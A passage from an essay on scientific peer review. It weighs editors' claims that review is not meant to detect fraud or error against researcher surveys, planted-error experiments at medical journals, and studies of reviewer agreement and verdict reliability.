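But a journal can ask whether work is sound without asking the reviewer to verify it. A reviewer could read the nausea trial, decide that a placebo comparison with 30 patients in each group was a sensible design, and call it sound without recomputing anything. That reviewer would find the wrong p-value only if the journal asked for the calculation to be redone, or if the reviewer decided that judging soundness required it.

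Glonti's scoping review describes a study of the forms that reviewers for surgical journals use to grade manuscripts. Journals with higher impact factors (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles) more often asked about statistical analysis, ethics and conflicts of interest, while those with lower impact factors more often asked for general assessments of novelty, validity and importance. This suggests that selective journals do not necessarily pay less attention to technical quality.

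### Fraud and error in editors' disclaimers

Editors and publishers often say that peer review is not designed to detect fraud, and research on how they assess papers supports them. Bornmann, Nast and Daniel examined this in *Do editors and referees look for signs of scientific misconduct* (2008), after the stem-cell researcher Woo Suk Hwang published fabricated results in *Science*. They gathered 46 studies of the criteria editors and referees used, or the reasons they gave for accepting and rejecting papers, and found 572 criteria and reasons after merging duplicates. None concerned fabricated or falsified data. Ten concerned ethics, and most of those were about publishing the same work more than once.

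Bornmann and colleagues think trust may be the main explanation. They quote a reviewer of one of Hwang's papers, who told a reporter, "You look at the data and do not assume it's fraud". The rule had exceptions even then, such as the *Journal of the American Society for Information Science and Technology*, which asked its referees to look for suspected fabrication, plagiarism and duplicate publication.

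However, the same list contains many criteria about correctness, including accurate statistical data, logical rigour, conclusions that the data do not warrant and "errors in the article". Relevance and writing accounted for more than half of all the criteria, but the number of criteria on a subject doesn't show how much weight referees gave it. When the researchers ranked the subjects by importance within each study, the discussion of results was highly important in 50% of the rankings, compared with 24% each for relevance and writing. Criteria about the discussion of results mainly concern whether conclusions are correct and follow from the data. Most of the studies covered the social and behavioural sciences or public health, so this may not hold in physics or chemistry.

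The statements that Glonti and colleagues collected for their scoping review show a similar difference between fraud and error. Fifty-five said that reviewers should consider ethical aspects and report concerns, including about manipulated data. Only four said that reviewers should specifically check for plagiarism or fraud, and two said that they need not detect fraud. These are consistent if reviewers should report whatever looks suspicious but have no duty to search for fraud. Twenty-nine statements told reviewers to identify flaws, and none on the list excused them from detecting errors. The closest were nine that warned them not to be too critical or to "nit-pick".

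A claim that review was not designed to detect error would be much stronger than the usual claim that it was not designed to detect fraud. If it were true, even a reviewer who missed the alternation in the nausea trial would not be at fault.

Writers sometimes move from claims about fraud to claims about error without saying so. The Rheumatologist's *Post-Publication Peer Review* discusses a *New England Journal of Medicine* article that the Rheumatologist writer considers fraudulent, and states that peer review "was not designed to detect fraud". The next sentence explains that reviewers do not typically repeat the authors' calculations to check the p-value. But a wrong p-value is usually a mistake rather than fraud, so someone who accepts the point about fraud could easily conclude that it also excuses a reviewer who missed an arithmetical error.

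Other remarks describe how well review works without settling its purpose. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Trusting Blind Peers* (2009) calls peer review "unable to identify errors and intentional fraud" but also highly desirable. Failing to catch errors doesn't show that review was never meant to catch them. A reader made a similar point in a comment on Baldwin's interview with The Scholarly Kitchen, arguing that peer review's poor record on fraud doesn't establish that catching fraud should not be its job.

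Duplicated images, like a wrong p-value, can be a mistake or fraud. Discover Magazine's *Should Peer Review Catch Fraud?* describes a cancer paper in *Nature Cell Biology* that used identical images for supposedly different mice. Anonymous users of PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published papers, noticed this and other anomalies, and the paper was retracted three months after publication. The duplicates were visible in the paper, and a reviewer could have asked about them without accusing anyone.

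Baldwin says in the interview that reviewers who suspect fraud have to decide whether to say so in the report, tell the editor privately or just call the conclusions unconvincing, and that junior scientists especially may worry about seeming petty or malicious. The editors Glonti's team interviewed had a partial solution, since their submission systems typically give reviewers a separate box for confidential comments, where they can raise suspicions of misconduct without the authors seeing them.

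The clearest disclaimer about errors comes from Kent Anderson, a former publishing executive at *Science* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In *Why our peer review system is a toothless watchdog*, Oransky and Marcus quote him as writing that reviewers do not check all the datasets or rerun p-values unless a statistical reviewer is involved, and that even statistical reviewers often check the methods, sample some of the data and move on. His disclaimer would cover the p-value in the nausea trial, but not the alternation.

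So these editors and publishers mostly say that reviewers aren't responsible for verification, or for detecting fraud, because that usually requires verification. They don't excuse reviewers from catching errors that a competent reader could see. Mathematics may be different, since a proof is on the page and a referee could in principle check every step.

### What researchers expect

Researchers expect more from peer review than editors' disclaimers suggest. Sense About Science, a British group that promotes public understanding of science, asked authors and reviewers what review should do and what it can do. According to *Peer Review Survey 2009* (2009), 79% thought it should detect fraud and 33% thought it could. For plagiarism the figures were 81% and 38%. Many respondents wanted reviewers to do something they believed reviewers couldn't do. The survey can therefore be used to support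 either side of an argument about what peer review is for, depending on which of the two answers one quotes.

Taylor & Francis, an academic publisher, asked researchers similar questions in 2015. Devine (2017), who works there, reports that they rated two aims of peer review highest: improving the article and checking that its methods were appropriate and robust. In science, technology and medicine, researchers rated detecting fraud at 7.7 out of 10 as an aim and 6 for what happens in practice, the largest gap between the two ratings in those fields.

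Rowley and Sbaffi (2018), in *Academics' attitudes towards peer review in scholarly journals*, analysed 7,875 people's answers to the same survey. Respondents rated how well review currently works, giving an average of 7.44 for checking the methods and 5.91 for detecting fraud. The survey listed checking factual accuracy as a separate aim, and the researchers report that academics agreed peer review could do this too. Respondents evidently saw accuracy as part of the reviewer's job. However, only 9.1% of those invited replied, and all of them had published with Taylor & Francis, so they had had at least one good experience of review.

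In the same data, people who had only been authors rated every benefit of review highest, those who had also reviewed rated it lower, and those who had also been editors rated it lowest. Most of the statistically significant differences were between authors and reviewers. Rowley and Sbaffi suggest that people lose confidence in the process as they see more papers go through it. If so, readers who have never reviewed anything might have the highest expectations.

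In Ware's survey, 64% of authors said that review of their last published paper had identified scientific errors, and 51% reported some improvement in the identification of statistical errors. These answers suggest that at least some reviewers look for errors. But authors can only report errors that someone found, so the survey can't show how many were left. Ware suspects that reviewers miss many statistical errors, citing a study that found statistical inconsistencies in 38% of papers in *Nature* and 25% in the *BMJ*.

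The survey also asked about the kind of checking that could expose the copied patients in the nausea trial. Of the reviewers, 63% said that reviewing authors' data was desirable in principle and 51% said they would be prepared to do it, but 40% called it unrealistic to expect this of reviewers. Agreeing in a questionnaire takes no effort, and the busiest reviewers were already handling more papers than they wanted. Still, many reviewers seem willing to check data if editors ask and authors supply the files.

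Sense About Science repeated its survey in 2019 with more than 3,000 researchers. *International survey finds researchers want research outputs to be accompanied by better quality indicators* (2019) reports 75% satisfaction with peer review, up from 69% ten years earlier. Yet 37% had doubted the quality of some of the research they had come across in the past week. *Quality, trust & peer review* (2019), a summary by the science editors' association EASE, concludes that researchers no longer rely on peer review to guarantee quality and often cross-check published work.

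Even so, in a later survey of over 3,000 researchers about the effects of the pandemic, 74% called publication in a peer-reviewed journal the most important marker of reliability, according to Research Information's *Increased public scrutiny of scientific research, report finds*. A researcher can treat peer review as the best available sign of reliability and still check a paper before building on it.

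The respondents in all of these surveys were researchers, so the results are weak evidence of what the public expects. In 2009, only 30% of respondents believed the public understood the term "peer review". Most patients and journalists can't cross-check a trial the way a specialist can, so they have more reason to trust the label.

### The disclaimers and the label

Ivan Oransky and Adam Marcus, the founders of Retraction Watch, object to this combination of modest claims and a prestigious label. They list things that various people have said peer review is not designed to do: detect fraud, rerun statistics, detect plagiarism, catch irresponsible practices such as sending the same content to several journals, spot ethics problems, and keep really bad research from being published. They then ask what is left. They also complain that editors still tell journalists not to write about anything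 that hasn't been through peer review.

The complaint has some merit. Sense About Science, for instance, has called peer review the "essential arbiter of scientific quality". A publisher shouldn't benefit from that reputation and then say, whenever a bad paper comes out, that reviewers were never supposed to catch that problem.

But Oransky and Marcus combine statements by people who never agreed on a common position. Only three of their six items come from people in publishing, and two of those are from Anderson. The remark about plagiarism comes from a medical research charity, and the one about fraud comes from a journalist describing what editors say. Some of the statements are also more modest than they look in the list. Anderson's point about bad research was that one journal can't stop authors from publishing a rejected paper elsewhere. That is true, as Carlisle's rejected trials illustrate,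 but the first journal can still find the errors.

The statement on ethics is weaker. Jaap van Harten, an executive publisher at Elsevier, said that spotting ethics issues is not the reviewer's role. He compared dishonest authors to shoplifters, who are to blame for a theft even if the shop failed to protect its goods. He is right about the blame, but a shop that is robbed loses its own money, whereas a bad trial mostly harms patients and other researchers, who had no say in how carefully the journal checked it.

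The best reply to the complaint came two years before Devine's article, in a review of the Taylor & Francis survey. The Scholarly Kitchen (2015) criticised the survey for asking about "the purpose" of peer review and offering a list that ran from improving papers to detecting fraud. It compared this to asking a carpenter what a toolbox is for, and listing jobs from hanging a picture to checking whether a house's wiring meets the legal code. On this view, peer review is a set of tools for different jobs. An editor can ask one person about the drug, hire another to check the statistics, run software to look for plagiarism and request the spreadsheet. Peer review can therefore be worth having even if an ordinary reviewer's report can't detect fraud.

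This answers the charge that nothing is left. It also fits what editors told Glonti's team, since they wanted different things from reviewers depending on whether their journal had a statistical reviewer. But if peer review is a toolbox, the label "peer-reviewed" is less informative, because it doesn't show which tools the journal used on a given paper. A doctor reading the nausea trial can't tell from the label whether a statistician recomputed the p-value or an anaesthetist spent an hour on the paper and thought the result looked about right.

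## How many planted errors do reviewers find?

In three large experiments, two at the *BMJ* and one at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, the average reviewer mentioned between a quarter and a third of the serious errors planted in a medical paper. The experimenters asked for an ordinary report rather than a search for errors, so the results show how reviewers usually review.

### Eight weaknesses in a BMJ paper

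In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn tested whether reviewers do better work if they can't see who wrote a paper, or if they have to sign their reports. They took a paper on cognitive impairment and mortality in older people that the *BMJ* had already accepted. With its authors' consent, they introduced eight weaknesses, including inconsistent statistics and misinterpreted findings. They sent the altered paper to 420 reviewers in five groups, and 221 (53%) returned a report.

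The average reviewer commented on two of the eight weaknesses. Group averages ranged from 1.7 to 2.1, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign clearly changed the number of errors they found.

One group received the paper in the journal's usual way and did not know about the study. Another group reviewed it under the same conditions but knew about the study. If reviewers had missed errors because they put less effort into an artificial exercise, the unaware group should have done better, but there is no sign that it did. This is weak evidence because the published summary gives only a combined average of 1.9 for the two groups. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, a survey of experiments on peer review, Boudreau (2026) also points out that the trial had so few reviewers in each group that it could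 have missed a real effect.

### Twenty-three errors in a migraine trial

In the same year Baxt, Waeckerle, Berlin and Callaham published *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*. Three of them were editors at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The four made up a paper about a placebo-controlled trial in which the drug propranolol relieved migraine, and planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in it. The invented researchers had tossed a coin at midnight to choose the next day's treatment, so every patient who came on a given day received the same one. They gave no criteria for including patients, measured pain on an unvalidated scale, and drew conclusions that their results did not support. The paper also had duplicated tables, misspelled drug names and a few fabricated citations.

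Two months before sending out the paper, the journal told its reviewers that it would soon assess their performance, without saying how or when, and let them opt out. Of the 262 reviewers who were sent the paper, 203 returned reports and 199 of those recommended a verdict. The 15 who recommended acceptance mentioned 17.3% of the major errors, the 67 who wanted revisions mentioned 29.6%, and the 117 who recommended rejection mentioned 39.1%. Reviewers who found more errors were evidently more willing to reject the paper, but even those who rejected it didn't mention about six of the ten major errors.

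The most worrying finding is that 68% of the reviewers did not notice that the results did not support the conclusions. Reviewers in Chauvin's study ranked this check near the top of their tasks, and reviewers can do it with only the manuscript.

Boudreau reads the verdicts more favourably. Only 7% of reviewers recommended acceptance, so the chance that a majority of three such reviewers would have voted to accept the paper was about 1.5%. But this calculation leaves out the 67 reviewers who asked for revisions. By the same arithmetic, the chance that at least two of three reviewers would have recommended acceptance or revision is about 37%. The authors would then have revised the paper using reports that mentioned, on average, about three of the ten major errors.

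### Three papers and a day of training

In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) tested whether training improved the work of *BMJ* reviewers. They added nine major and five minor errors to each of three published reports of randomised trials. The trials covered general topics such as medical records and communication, so reviewers did not need to know about a particular disease. The researchers assessed 1,256 reviewers, of whom 609 agreed to take part.

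The researchers asked all of them to review the first paper before any training. One group then attended a full-day workshop on how to appraise randomised trials and what *BMJ* editors want from a report. A second group received a self-teaching package based on the same material, and a third got no training. The second paper followed two to three months later, and the third about six months after that. Reviewers received the *BMJ*'s standard guidance each time and knew that the papers were part of a study.

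Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) later reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* that, across all the groups, reviewers mentioned an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on predatory publishing.

Training helped a little. On the second paper, untrained reviewers mentioned an average of 2.13 of the nine major errors, compared with 2.96 for those who had attended the workshop and 3.14 for those who had used the package. On the third paper the averages were 2.71, 3.18 and 3.37, and the differences were no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for how each reviewer had done at the start. About four in five of the trained reviewers had expected their reviews to improve. Editors who rated the reports without knowing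 who had been trained saw only a small difference.

The training had a clearer effect on verdicts. For the second paper, 92% of the self-taught group and 84% of the workshop group recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the untrained group. Schroter and colleagues considered rejection the right verdict for papers this poor. But the training may also have made reviewers harsher, and the experiment can't rule this out because it included no sound papers.

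In all three papers, reviewers found the biased randomisation more often than any other error. Over 60% of those who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with less than 40% of the others. The alternation in the nausea trial is the same kind of fault, so a *BMJ* reviewer would perhaps have had a slightly better than even chance of reporting it. That is poor for a fault visible in the methods section. Schroter and colleagues warn editors that reviewers are particularly likely to miss errors about a study's context, which presumably includes how it relates to earlier research.

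### The same errors with a different result

Reviewers find fewer errors when a paper reports that a treatment worked. Science News' *Journal bias* describes an experiment that Seth Leopold, an orthopaedic surgeon at the University of Washington, presented at a conference on peer review. His team wrote two versions of a paper about a made-up trial of antibiotics for patients having joint replacements or spine surgery. In the trial, all the patients received a dose before the operation, and half continued the antibiotics for 24 hours afterwards. One version reported that one of the treatments did better, and the other reported no clear difference. The versions were otherwise the same and contained the same five errors, which were subtle enough that finding them required careful reading.

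The team randomly sent one of the two versions to each of 238 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals, and 210 returned reports. Reviewers of the version with no difference mentioned an average of 0.85 of the five errors, compared with 0.41 for reviewers of the positive version. Reviewers of the positive version also scored its methods section higher (8.24 against 7.53), although the wording was identical. Of these reviewers, 97% recommended publication, compared with 80% for the other version.

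The reviewers were randomly assigned a version, so the two groups should have been about equally skilled. Some reviewers of the positive version therefore probably missed errors they would have caught if the result had been less welcome. Neither lack of skill nor lack of access to the data can explain those misses. But lack of skill or effort may still explain most of the others, because even the more critical group mentioned fewer than one error in five.

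An older experiment had a similar result. In 1977 Michael Mahoney sent 75 behavioural scientists versions of a paper with different results and an internal contradiction. About 71% of those whose version had results against the paper's hypothesis noticed the contradiction, compared with 31% of those whose version supported it. Boudreau cautions that Mahoney divided only 67 completed reviews among five versions, so differences between the reviewers could explain some of this gap. Povl Riis, a former editor of the *Danish Medical Journal*, told Science News that Scandinavian reviewers who read a paper in English rated it higher, and missed more of its planted errors, than those who read it in their own language.

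The table compares the experiments that reported an average. For the *Annals* paper, the average combines the figures for the three verdicts.

| Experiment | Errors planted | Average mentioned | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee, *BMJ* | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Baxt, *Annals* | 10 major | 3.4 | 34% |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 9 major | 2.58 | 29% |
| Schroter and colleagues, second paper | 9 major | 2.71 | 30% |
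| Schroter and colleagues, third paper | 9 major | 3.0 | 33% |
| Leopold, no difference | 5 | 0.85 | 17% |
| Leopold, positive result | 5 | 0.41 | 8% |

### What review changes in real papers

Nobody has a full list of the errors in a real submission, but researchers can check whether it leaves out something it should report. *Impact of peer review on reports of randomised trials* (Hopewell, Collins and colleagues, 2014) compared the first and last versions of 93 trial reports against the CONSORT checklist. The reports were published in 2012 by journals in the BMC series, which post every version of a paper online with the reviewers' comments.

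Thirty-five of the reports (38%) never explained how the researchers had produced the random sequence that decided which treatment each patient got. Another 11 added this information during review, so the omission was fixed in 11 of 46 cases, or about a quarter. Fewer reports fixed the omission of allocation concealment, the steps that stop staff from learning which treatment the next patient will get. Nine added a description of it and 50 never had one. For blinding, 11 added the information and 46 did not. These rates are close to those in the planted-error experiments. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a similar finding from another set of trials, in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies.

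An omission is not quite an error, since the researchers may have randomised their patients properly and forgotten to describe it. But it can hide an error, as it would have if the nausea trial's report had not mentioned the alternation. In the BMC sample, reviewers commented on trial design, such as randomisation or blinding, in only 29 of the 93 papers.

Reviewers did improve these papers in other ways. In 27 cases, authors toned down their conclusions to match the results after a reviewer's comment. But some requests did harm. In 15 papers, authors added unplanned analyses at reviewers' request and did not disclose this to readers. This matters because researchers who keep analysing the same data in new ways will eventually find something by chance. In three papers, reviewers' comments led authors to overstate their conclusions.

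Hopewell and colleagues could study only published papers. If reviewers spotted the worst trials and the journals rejected them, that success is missing from the figures. The researchers also couldn't see most comments from the academic editors, who may have asked for some of the changes themselves.

A small study of the *BMJ* is much more favourable. In *Assessment of Errors in Peer Reviews Published With Articles in The BMJ*, Arthur read the published review files of 12 research articles from July 2021, with reports by 45 reviewers. Arthur scored each file from 1 to 5 for how well the process had detected and managed errors in the study, and the median was 4.5. The median was only 2 for questioning the medical beliefs behind a study, such as whether its diagnostic categories made sense.

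Arthur scored the whole process, including the editors' letters and the authors' replies, which is closer to how a journal works than testing reviewers one at a time. But the scores are one person's impressions of a few articles that a selective journal chose to publish. Arthur also had no independent list of the errors in each paper, so a wrong p-value that Arthur and the reviewers all missed would not have lowered the score. This makes the study much weaker evidence about detection than the experiments, in which the researchers knew what errors the papers contained.

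### What a detection rate leaves out

Some of the experiments' flaws make reviewers look worse than they are. The experimenters could count an error only if a reviewer wrote it down. A reviewer who noticed five faults and mentioned the two most serious would have scored two, so Boudreau suggests treating the *Annals* figures as a lower bound on what reviewers detected. The counting itself seems reliable. In the *BMJ* training trial, two researchers separately counted the major errors in each report, and their totals agreed closely.

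The detection rate may also depend on how many errors the experimenters planted. In the *BMJ* and *Annals* experiments, reviewers mentioned about two or three serious errors whether the paper contained eight, nine or ten. *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review*, on an NHS website, summarises an editorial that mentions 260 readers who missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report, so they found about two each. Reviewers may tend to write up two or three serious problems and then stop, as one *BMJ* reviewer described doing in a letter to Times Higher Education. If so, experimenters can lower the detection rate just by adding more errors.

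Most real papers probably contain fewer errors than the test papers. *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* compares 50 retracted trial reports with 50 unretracted ones, and finds a median of four discrepancies in the retracted reports and zero in the others. Discrepancies are only one type of error, and these papers had already been through review, but the comparison suggests that a paper with 14 or 23 faults is unusual. Leopold's reviewers did even worse with only five errors to find, though these were subtle. Boudreau proposes sending out versions of a paper with different numbers of errors, including none, and comparing how often reviewers reject them.

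A version without errors would also help measure how often reviewers object to something that is correct, which none of these experiments reported. A reviewer who objected to every sentence would have had a perfect detection rate but been useless to an editor. Without a count of unfounded objections, it is hard to know whether the trained reviewers at the *BMJ* had become more accurate or just objected more.

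Journals also usually rely on more than one reviewer. If each reviewer independently had a 30% chance of mentioning any given error, two would together mention 51% of the errors and three would mention 66%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because reviewers tend to find the same errors, and a second reviewer will often repeat the complaint about randomisation. On the other hand, an editor can choose reviewers who know the subject, whereas the *Annals* team sent a migraine paper to nearly everyone on the journal's list.

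Other features of the experiments may have made reviewers look better. Reviewers who dropped out of the training trial after the first paper had found fewer major errors in it than those who stayed (2.11 against 2.67), so the later averages come from a somewhat stronger group. Some participants searched for the test papers, found the published originals and realised that someone had tampered with the test versions, so they searched harder for errors. Others who found the originals assumed that the papers must be good. Schroter and colleagues doubt that any of this changes their conclusions.

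Reviewers could find most of the planted errors by reading the manuscript. The experiments therefore reasonably test the plausibility judgement that editors say they want, but they barely test verification. None of them asked reviewers to find copied patient records in a spreadsheet, for example. If reviewers miss most of the faults visible on the page, they will presumably do no better with faults hidden in data they never receive.

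Most of this evidence is old, and newer studies don't always measure how many errors reviewers find. In *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* (2017), Wong, Strowd and colleagues gave trainee neurologists in the United States five papers with ten planted errors each. They tested the trainees' knowledge of statistics and assessed the overall quality of their reviews, but did not count the errors they found. Trainees who discussed their reviews with a mentor did not write significantly better reviews than those who worked alone.

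Nearly all the test papers were also medical, and most described randomised trials, which have a well-known list of things that can go wrong. Reviewers in a field without such a list might miss more.

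## If reviewers are asked for judgement, is a low detection rate a failure?

Richard Smith, who edited the *BMJ* from 1991 to 2004, argued in Times Higher Education in 2015 that the planted-error experiments show that peer review doesn't work. In one *BMJ* experiment, he wrote, the median reviewer found two of eight errors, nobody found more than five, and a fifth of reviewers found none. (He remembered sending the paper to 300 reviewers, but the researchers reported 420.) He added that journals had rejected Nobel prizewinning research, and that reviewing cost an estimated £1.9 billion worldwide in 2008. A 2007 Cochrane review had found little evidence that editorial peer review ensures the quality of biomedical research. Smith wanted journals to stop reviewing finished papers and let authors publish everything online.

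Smith also says that review can't be working because most published findings are wrong, but we don't know how many more would be wrong without it. The detection rates are stronger evidence, because the experimenters knew what errors there were to find.

### Three fatal flaws and an offer

Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, had reviewed the altered paper without knowing that it was part of an experiment. In a letter responding to Smith, she said she had sent the *BMJ* a list of three fatal flaws and a note saying that the paper would probably never be publishable. She had offered to look more closely if the editors wanted fuller comments for the authors, but they never asked. Greenhalgh was sure that many other reviewers had done the same, and accused the *BMJ*'s staff of treating review as a technical task ("spotting errors") rather than a scholarly one of interpretation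 and judgement.

If Greenhalgh is right about the other reviewers, the measured detection rates may be far too low. The complaint about judgement implies that even a perfect count of detected errors would measure the wrong thing.

Smith replied that Greenhalgh had no evidence about what other reviewers did and, as far as Smith could remember, was wrong. Smith didn't offer any data either, but did have a good answer on judgement, that some of the planted errors concerned interpretation. Christopher Martyn, who helped run the experiment, says the same in *Peer review: some questions from Socrates*, an imaginary conversation between Socrates and a journal editor, who describes errors of "method, analysis, and interpretation". A reviewer who was thinking about what the results meant should therefore have found at least some of these errors.

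Smith had also already conceded part of Greenhalgh's point. In a 2004 paper on training reviewers, Schroter and colleagues, including Smith, wrote that some reviewers "may not have persisted in detecting all the errors" once they had found enough to condemn a paper. The reviewers in that later experiment knew they were in a study, but they could have stopped early for the same reason.

Early stopping probably explains some of the low counts. It can't easily explain the fifth of reviewers who mentioned no planted error, because someone who stops after finding enough to reject a paper has found something. A few of them may have found only faults that were in the original paper. Early stopping also doesn't fit the reviewers at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* who asked for revisions. They expected the authors to fix the paper, so they had good reason to list every fault, but they mentioned only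 about 30% of the major errors.

Greenhalgh's approach is also better for the editor than for later readers. An editor needs only one good reason to reject a paper. But the authors will probably send it to another journal, as Martyn's editor admits, and they can fix only the faults that someone has told them about.

### How many faults a reviewer needs to find

Suppose that one serious fault is enough to reject a paper, and that a reviewer has a 0.29 probability of noticing any given fault. This was roughly the detection rate for the first paper in the *BMJ* training trial, which had nine major errors. Suppose also that the reviewer notices faults independently, so that finding one doesn't change the chance of finding another. The chance of missing all nine is 0.71⁹, or about 5%, and the chance of rejecting the paper is

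1 − 0.71⁹ ≈ 0.95.

A reviewer who finds fewer than a third of the errors would therefore reject this paper 95% of the time. This is the best argument that a low detection rate may not matter much.

A reviewer who misses most faults can reliably reject a paper only if it has many serious ones, and Schroter and colleagues note that *BMJ* reviewers would not usually receive papers this bad. If a paper has only one serious fault, the same reviewer notices it and rejects the paper 29% of the time. The chance that at least one reviewer notices the fault is about 50% with two reviewers and about 64% with three. So even if one reviewer's objection were enough to stop a paper, three reviewers would let through more than a third of papers with a single fatal fault. The nausea trial would be such a paper if its only fault were its wrong p-value.

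The real reviewers also fell well short of 95%. For the first paper, 70% of the reviewers who went on to review another paper recommended rejection, as did 58% of those who dropped out. The *Annals* paper had ten major errors and a detection rate of 34%. By the same calculation, about 98% of its reviewers should have rejected it, but only 59% of those who gave a verdict did.

Part of the gap arises because reviewers did not notice faults independently. In the first *BMJ* paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, the number of major errors that reviewers mentioned had a standard deviation of 1.9. (The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread around their average.) With independent detection it would have been about

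√(9 × 0.29 × 0.71) ≈ 1.4.

The scores were more spread out than chance predicts, so some reviewers found many errors while others found almost none. Smith's figures for the earlier experiment have the same pattern. If each reviewer had an independent 25% chance of finding each of the eight errors, about 10% would have found none, but Smith reports twice that. The wide spread is further evidence against early stopping as the main explanation. If most reviewers had stopped at two or three errors, their scores would have been closer together than chance predicts.

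We can adjust the calculation for this with a standard model in which reviewers differ in how likely they are to notice errors (the beta-binomial). Fitted to the average of 2.58 and the standard deviation of 1.9, the model implies that about 14% of reviewers would miss all nine errors. The other 86% would have had at least one reason to reject the paper. Since only 58% to 70% recommended rejection, at least a sixth of the reviewers probably mentioned a major error without recommending rejection.

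These reviewers must have thought the errors less severe than the experimenters did, or thought that the authors could correct them. Correction is sometimes possible. Authors can tone down an exaggerated conclusion, but they can't randomise patients they have already treated. The effects of training also suggest that severity matters. Trained reviewers found only slightly more errors than untrained ones, but were clearly more likely to recommend rejection. They may have learned to recognise which errors are fatal as much as they learned to find errors.

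Deciding how much a fault matters is the scholarly judgement that Greenhalgh says reviewers are there to provide. So saying that the experiments only tested error-spotting doesn't excuse the gap.

### Reviewers as judges

The planted errors included unsupported conclusions, which test judgement directly, and most *Annals* reviewers failed to notice them. If review is meant to establish whether a paper is credible, a reviewer who misses an unsupported conclusion has failed at the main task.

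Another way to test judgement is to see whether reviewers of the same paper reach the same verdict. Kravitz, Franks and colleagues (2010), in *Editorial Peer Reviewers' Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, examined 5,881 reviews of 2,264 manuscripts at the *Journal of General Internal Medicine*. They used a statistic called kappa, which measures how much more often people agree than they would by chance:

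κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kravitz and colleagues found that reviewers at one journal agreed on whether to recommend rejection only slightly more often than chance predicts. The reviewers' kappa was 0.11, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Since 28% of reviews recommended rejection, two people picking verdicts at random at that rate would agree 0.28² + 0.72² of the time, or about 60%. A kappa of 0.11 means the reviewers agreed about 64% of the time. If one reviewer recommended rejecting a manuscript, the chance that another would too was about 36%, compared with 28% across all reviews.

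The reviewer's temperament seems to have affected the verdict more than the manuscript did. Verdicts had a correlation of 0.23 when the same reviewer judged different manuscripts, and 0.17 when different reviewers judged the same manuscript. Kravitz and colleagues calculate that an editor would need 18 reviewers per manuscript to reach a conventional standard of reliability, whereas the journal usually asked for three.

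This is one journal, and its kappa is low even for peer review. *The predictive validity of peer review* (Benda and Engels, 2011) cites a literature survey in which most estimates fall between 0.20 and 0.40. The journal's editors had also rejected nearly two-thirds of submissions before review, so the remaining manuscripts were probably more alike in quality, which makes agreement harder.

Benda and Engels don't think low agreement is necessarily a fault. Editors often pick reviewers with different expertise, who may comment on different parts of a paper without contradicting each other. If a statistician rejects the nausea trial because of its p-value and an anaesthetist thinks the drug looks useful, the editor learns something from both. This is a good defence of disagreement between reports, but a weaker one of disagreement between verdicts, because it doesn't explain why some reviewers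 are consistently harsher than others.

It also works only if the editor reads the reasons and doesn't just count votes. At the *Journal of General Internal Medicine*, editors rejected 20% of manuscripts when no reviewer recommended rejection, 71% when the reviewers disagreed and 88% when all of them recommended it. If editors treated a paper with one fatal fault the same way, the chance that at least one of three reviewers objects would still be 64%, but the chance that someone objects and the editor then rejects the paper would be roughly 46%.

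Kravitz and colleagues suggest that editors could stop asking for verdicts and ask only about a manuscript's strengths and weaknesses. Esarey (2017), in *Does Peer Review Identify the Best Papers?*, reaches a similar conclusion from a computer simulation. Three reviewers and an editor formed opinions of each paper that were correlated at 0.5, more agreement than real reviewers usually show. The simulated journal accepted about 10% of papers. When it followed a majority vote of the reviewers, the average reader would place 11.7% of its published papers below the 65th percentile. This fell to 5.6% when the editor ignored the votes and averaged everyone's detailed assessments, and to 1.4% if the editor had also rejected the weaker half of submissions beforehand.

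Esarey had to assume that reviewers' reports accurately convey what they think of a paper, which real reports don't always do. Still, these results make it harder to excuse missed errors by pointing to the reviewer's overall judgement, because the verdict, which expresses that judgement most directly, seems to be less useful to editors than the detailed comments.

### Do verdicts predict which papers turn out well?

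Reviewers could disagree a lot and still, on average, help editors choose better papers. Benda and Engels look at whether the papers that journals accept have more influence than the ones they reject. In a 1978 study of the *Journal of Clinical Investigation*, the journal's papers received about twice as many citations in their first four years as rejected papers that other journals published. Studies of three other journals, in chemistry, cardiology and neuroradiology, had similar results.

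But researchers may cite a paper more because it appeared in a famous journal. Benda and Engels found conflicting evidence on this and concluded that prestige probably increases citations, though not by enough to explain the whole difference.

Grant reviewers face a similar problem. A Swedish programme funded 20 of its 40 finalists. The funded and unfunded researchers had similar records when they applied, but the funded ones went on to attract more money and produce many more patents. A committee can appear to have predicted success that it helped to create. Benda and Engels think committees are better at rejecting the weakest applicants than at identifying the very best. In one biomedical fellowship scheme, about a third of the rejected applicants went on to do better than the median successful applicant.

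These studies are reasonable evidence that peer review selects for influence, but an influential paper can still be wrong. If the nausea trial were the first to test a popular drug, other researchers might cite it hundreds of times before anyone recomputed the p-value.

The evidence on correctness is thinner and less favourable. Heesen and Bright (2021), in *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?*, cite work finding that high-ranking journals retract more of their articles, publish more exaggerated effects and do not appear to publish methodologically sounder research than low-ranking ones. The retractions are hard to interpret because readers probably check papers in famous journals more closely. Esarey, however, cites a study finding that more selective journals publish methodologically better work on average. So reviewers and editors have some ability to pick papers that their colleagues will find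 useful, but it is much less clear that they can pick correct ones.

### From "not intended" to "not a failure"

A more general defence of reviewers who miss errors, which doesn't depend on how well they judge papers, is that nobody designed peer review to catch errors, so missing them is not a failure. The history of refereeing gives the premise some support, but the conclusion also requires the assumption that a practice can fail only at what its designers wanted it to do.

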